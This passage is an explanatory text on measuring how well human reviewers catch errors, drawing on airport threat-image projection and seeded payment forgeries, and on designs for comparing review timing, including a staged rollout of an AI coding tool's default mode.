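It takes many seeded errors to tell good reviewers from poor ones. At first, about 100 projected threats per screener were enough for 70 percent of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people. By the last half-year, when most screeners scored near the top, it took 189 to reach the same level. If 2.9 percent of items are seeded errors, a reviewer has to check about 3,450 items to see 100 of them. The mailbox owner, with 16 requests a morning, would need 216 mornings.

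Airports can use these records to study how screeners' performance changes within a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on aviation security, describes a study in which performance began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The hit rate first dropped by 2 percent and then declined faster as the shift went on. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes.

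The screening records contain no false-alarm rate because the system counted only the total number of rejected bags, many of which contained too much liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their hit rates, which gives screeners a reason to reject more bags without getting better at recognising threats. An airport could measure false alarms as well by projecting images of whole bags, including some harmless ones. Similarly, a firm could mix invented legitimate payment requests with the invented forgeries.

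Projection is meant to change behaviour. The added threats counteract the prevalence effect, and the feedback is supposed to keep screeners motivated. The measured catch rate therefore applies to screeners who meet an artificial threat in about one bag in 35, and it may fall if the airport turns the system off. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who meet threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the feedback shows that it contains no artificial threat. An owner who questions the printer's new account and learns that the request isn't a test might likewise conclude that it is genuine.

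### Changing the time of review in a working firm

Audits and seeded errors can measure how well people review under one arrangement. To learn the effect of moving the review, a firm has to compare two arrangements, most simply by comparing results before and after the change. This assumes that nothing else, such as a new model or a busy season, affected the results at the same time. The reason for the change can also distort the comparison. A firm that moves its review after losing €2,400 to a forger is acting after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better even without the change.

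When a new review process is introduced one team at a time, the teams still waiting can show what would have happened without it. Suppose one team's catch rate rises from 50 to 62 percent after the switch, while a team that hasn't switched rises from 48 to 55 percent over the same months. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 12 − 7 = 5 percentage points. This assumes that both teams would have improved equally without the change, and that the waiting team hasn't already begun to change its habits. If the effect grows over time, teams that switched long ago are a poor comparison for those that have just switched. Choosing the order at random makes it less likely that the most enthusiastic team goes first.

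Anthropic introduced auto mode in stages. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, with Enterprise customers to follow, and an October update announced it for most other Claude apps. Comparing customers before and after they got it would be better than comparing people who chose different modes. But the order depended on the type of plan, and a large company's usage may change over a few months in ways that an individual programmer's doesn't. Users who had already set a default mode kept that mode. Anthropic could have learned more by choosing at random which accounts got the new default first.

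If the firm assigns the groups at random, it doesn't have to assume that they would have changed in the same way, because they differ only by chance. The mailbox owner could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to approve payments one by one or check them all at 5 p.m. The bank releases the money at six, so either review can still stop a wrong payment. This test wouldn't suit an irreversible action, such as emailing a contract.

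Random assignment also relies on assumptions. What the owner learns on one day must not affect the next, which is doubtful after they have caught a forger. People also have to follow the assignment. If half of those assigned to a gate switch it off, a real advantage of 20 points will look like about 10 when the firm compares everyone as assigned. Comparing only those who complied would bring back the problem of people choosing their own mode. Without the controls of a laboratory experiment, the firm can only compare two whole arrangements, so it can't separate the effect of timing from the effects of the longer list and the extra information at 5 p.m.

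All three designs need the same measure of errors before and after the change, or in both groups. If the firm thoroughly audits the later review but not the earlier one, it will find more misses in the later review simply because it looked for them.

Comparing catch rates also takes many errors. Distinguishing a catch rate of 50 percent from one of 60 percent takes about 384 errors in each group. If 2 percent of payments are wrong, each group needs 19,200 payments, and an owner who assigns twelve payments a day by coin toss would need more than twelve years. Ten firms that each planted one forgery a day could collect the same number of errors in about 77 working days. They would need somewhat longer if we account for the same people judging many of the forgeries.
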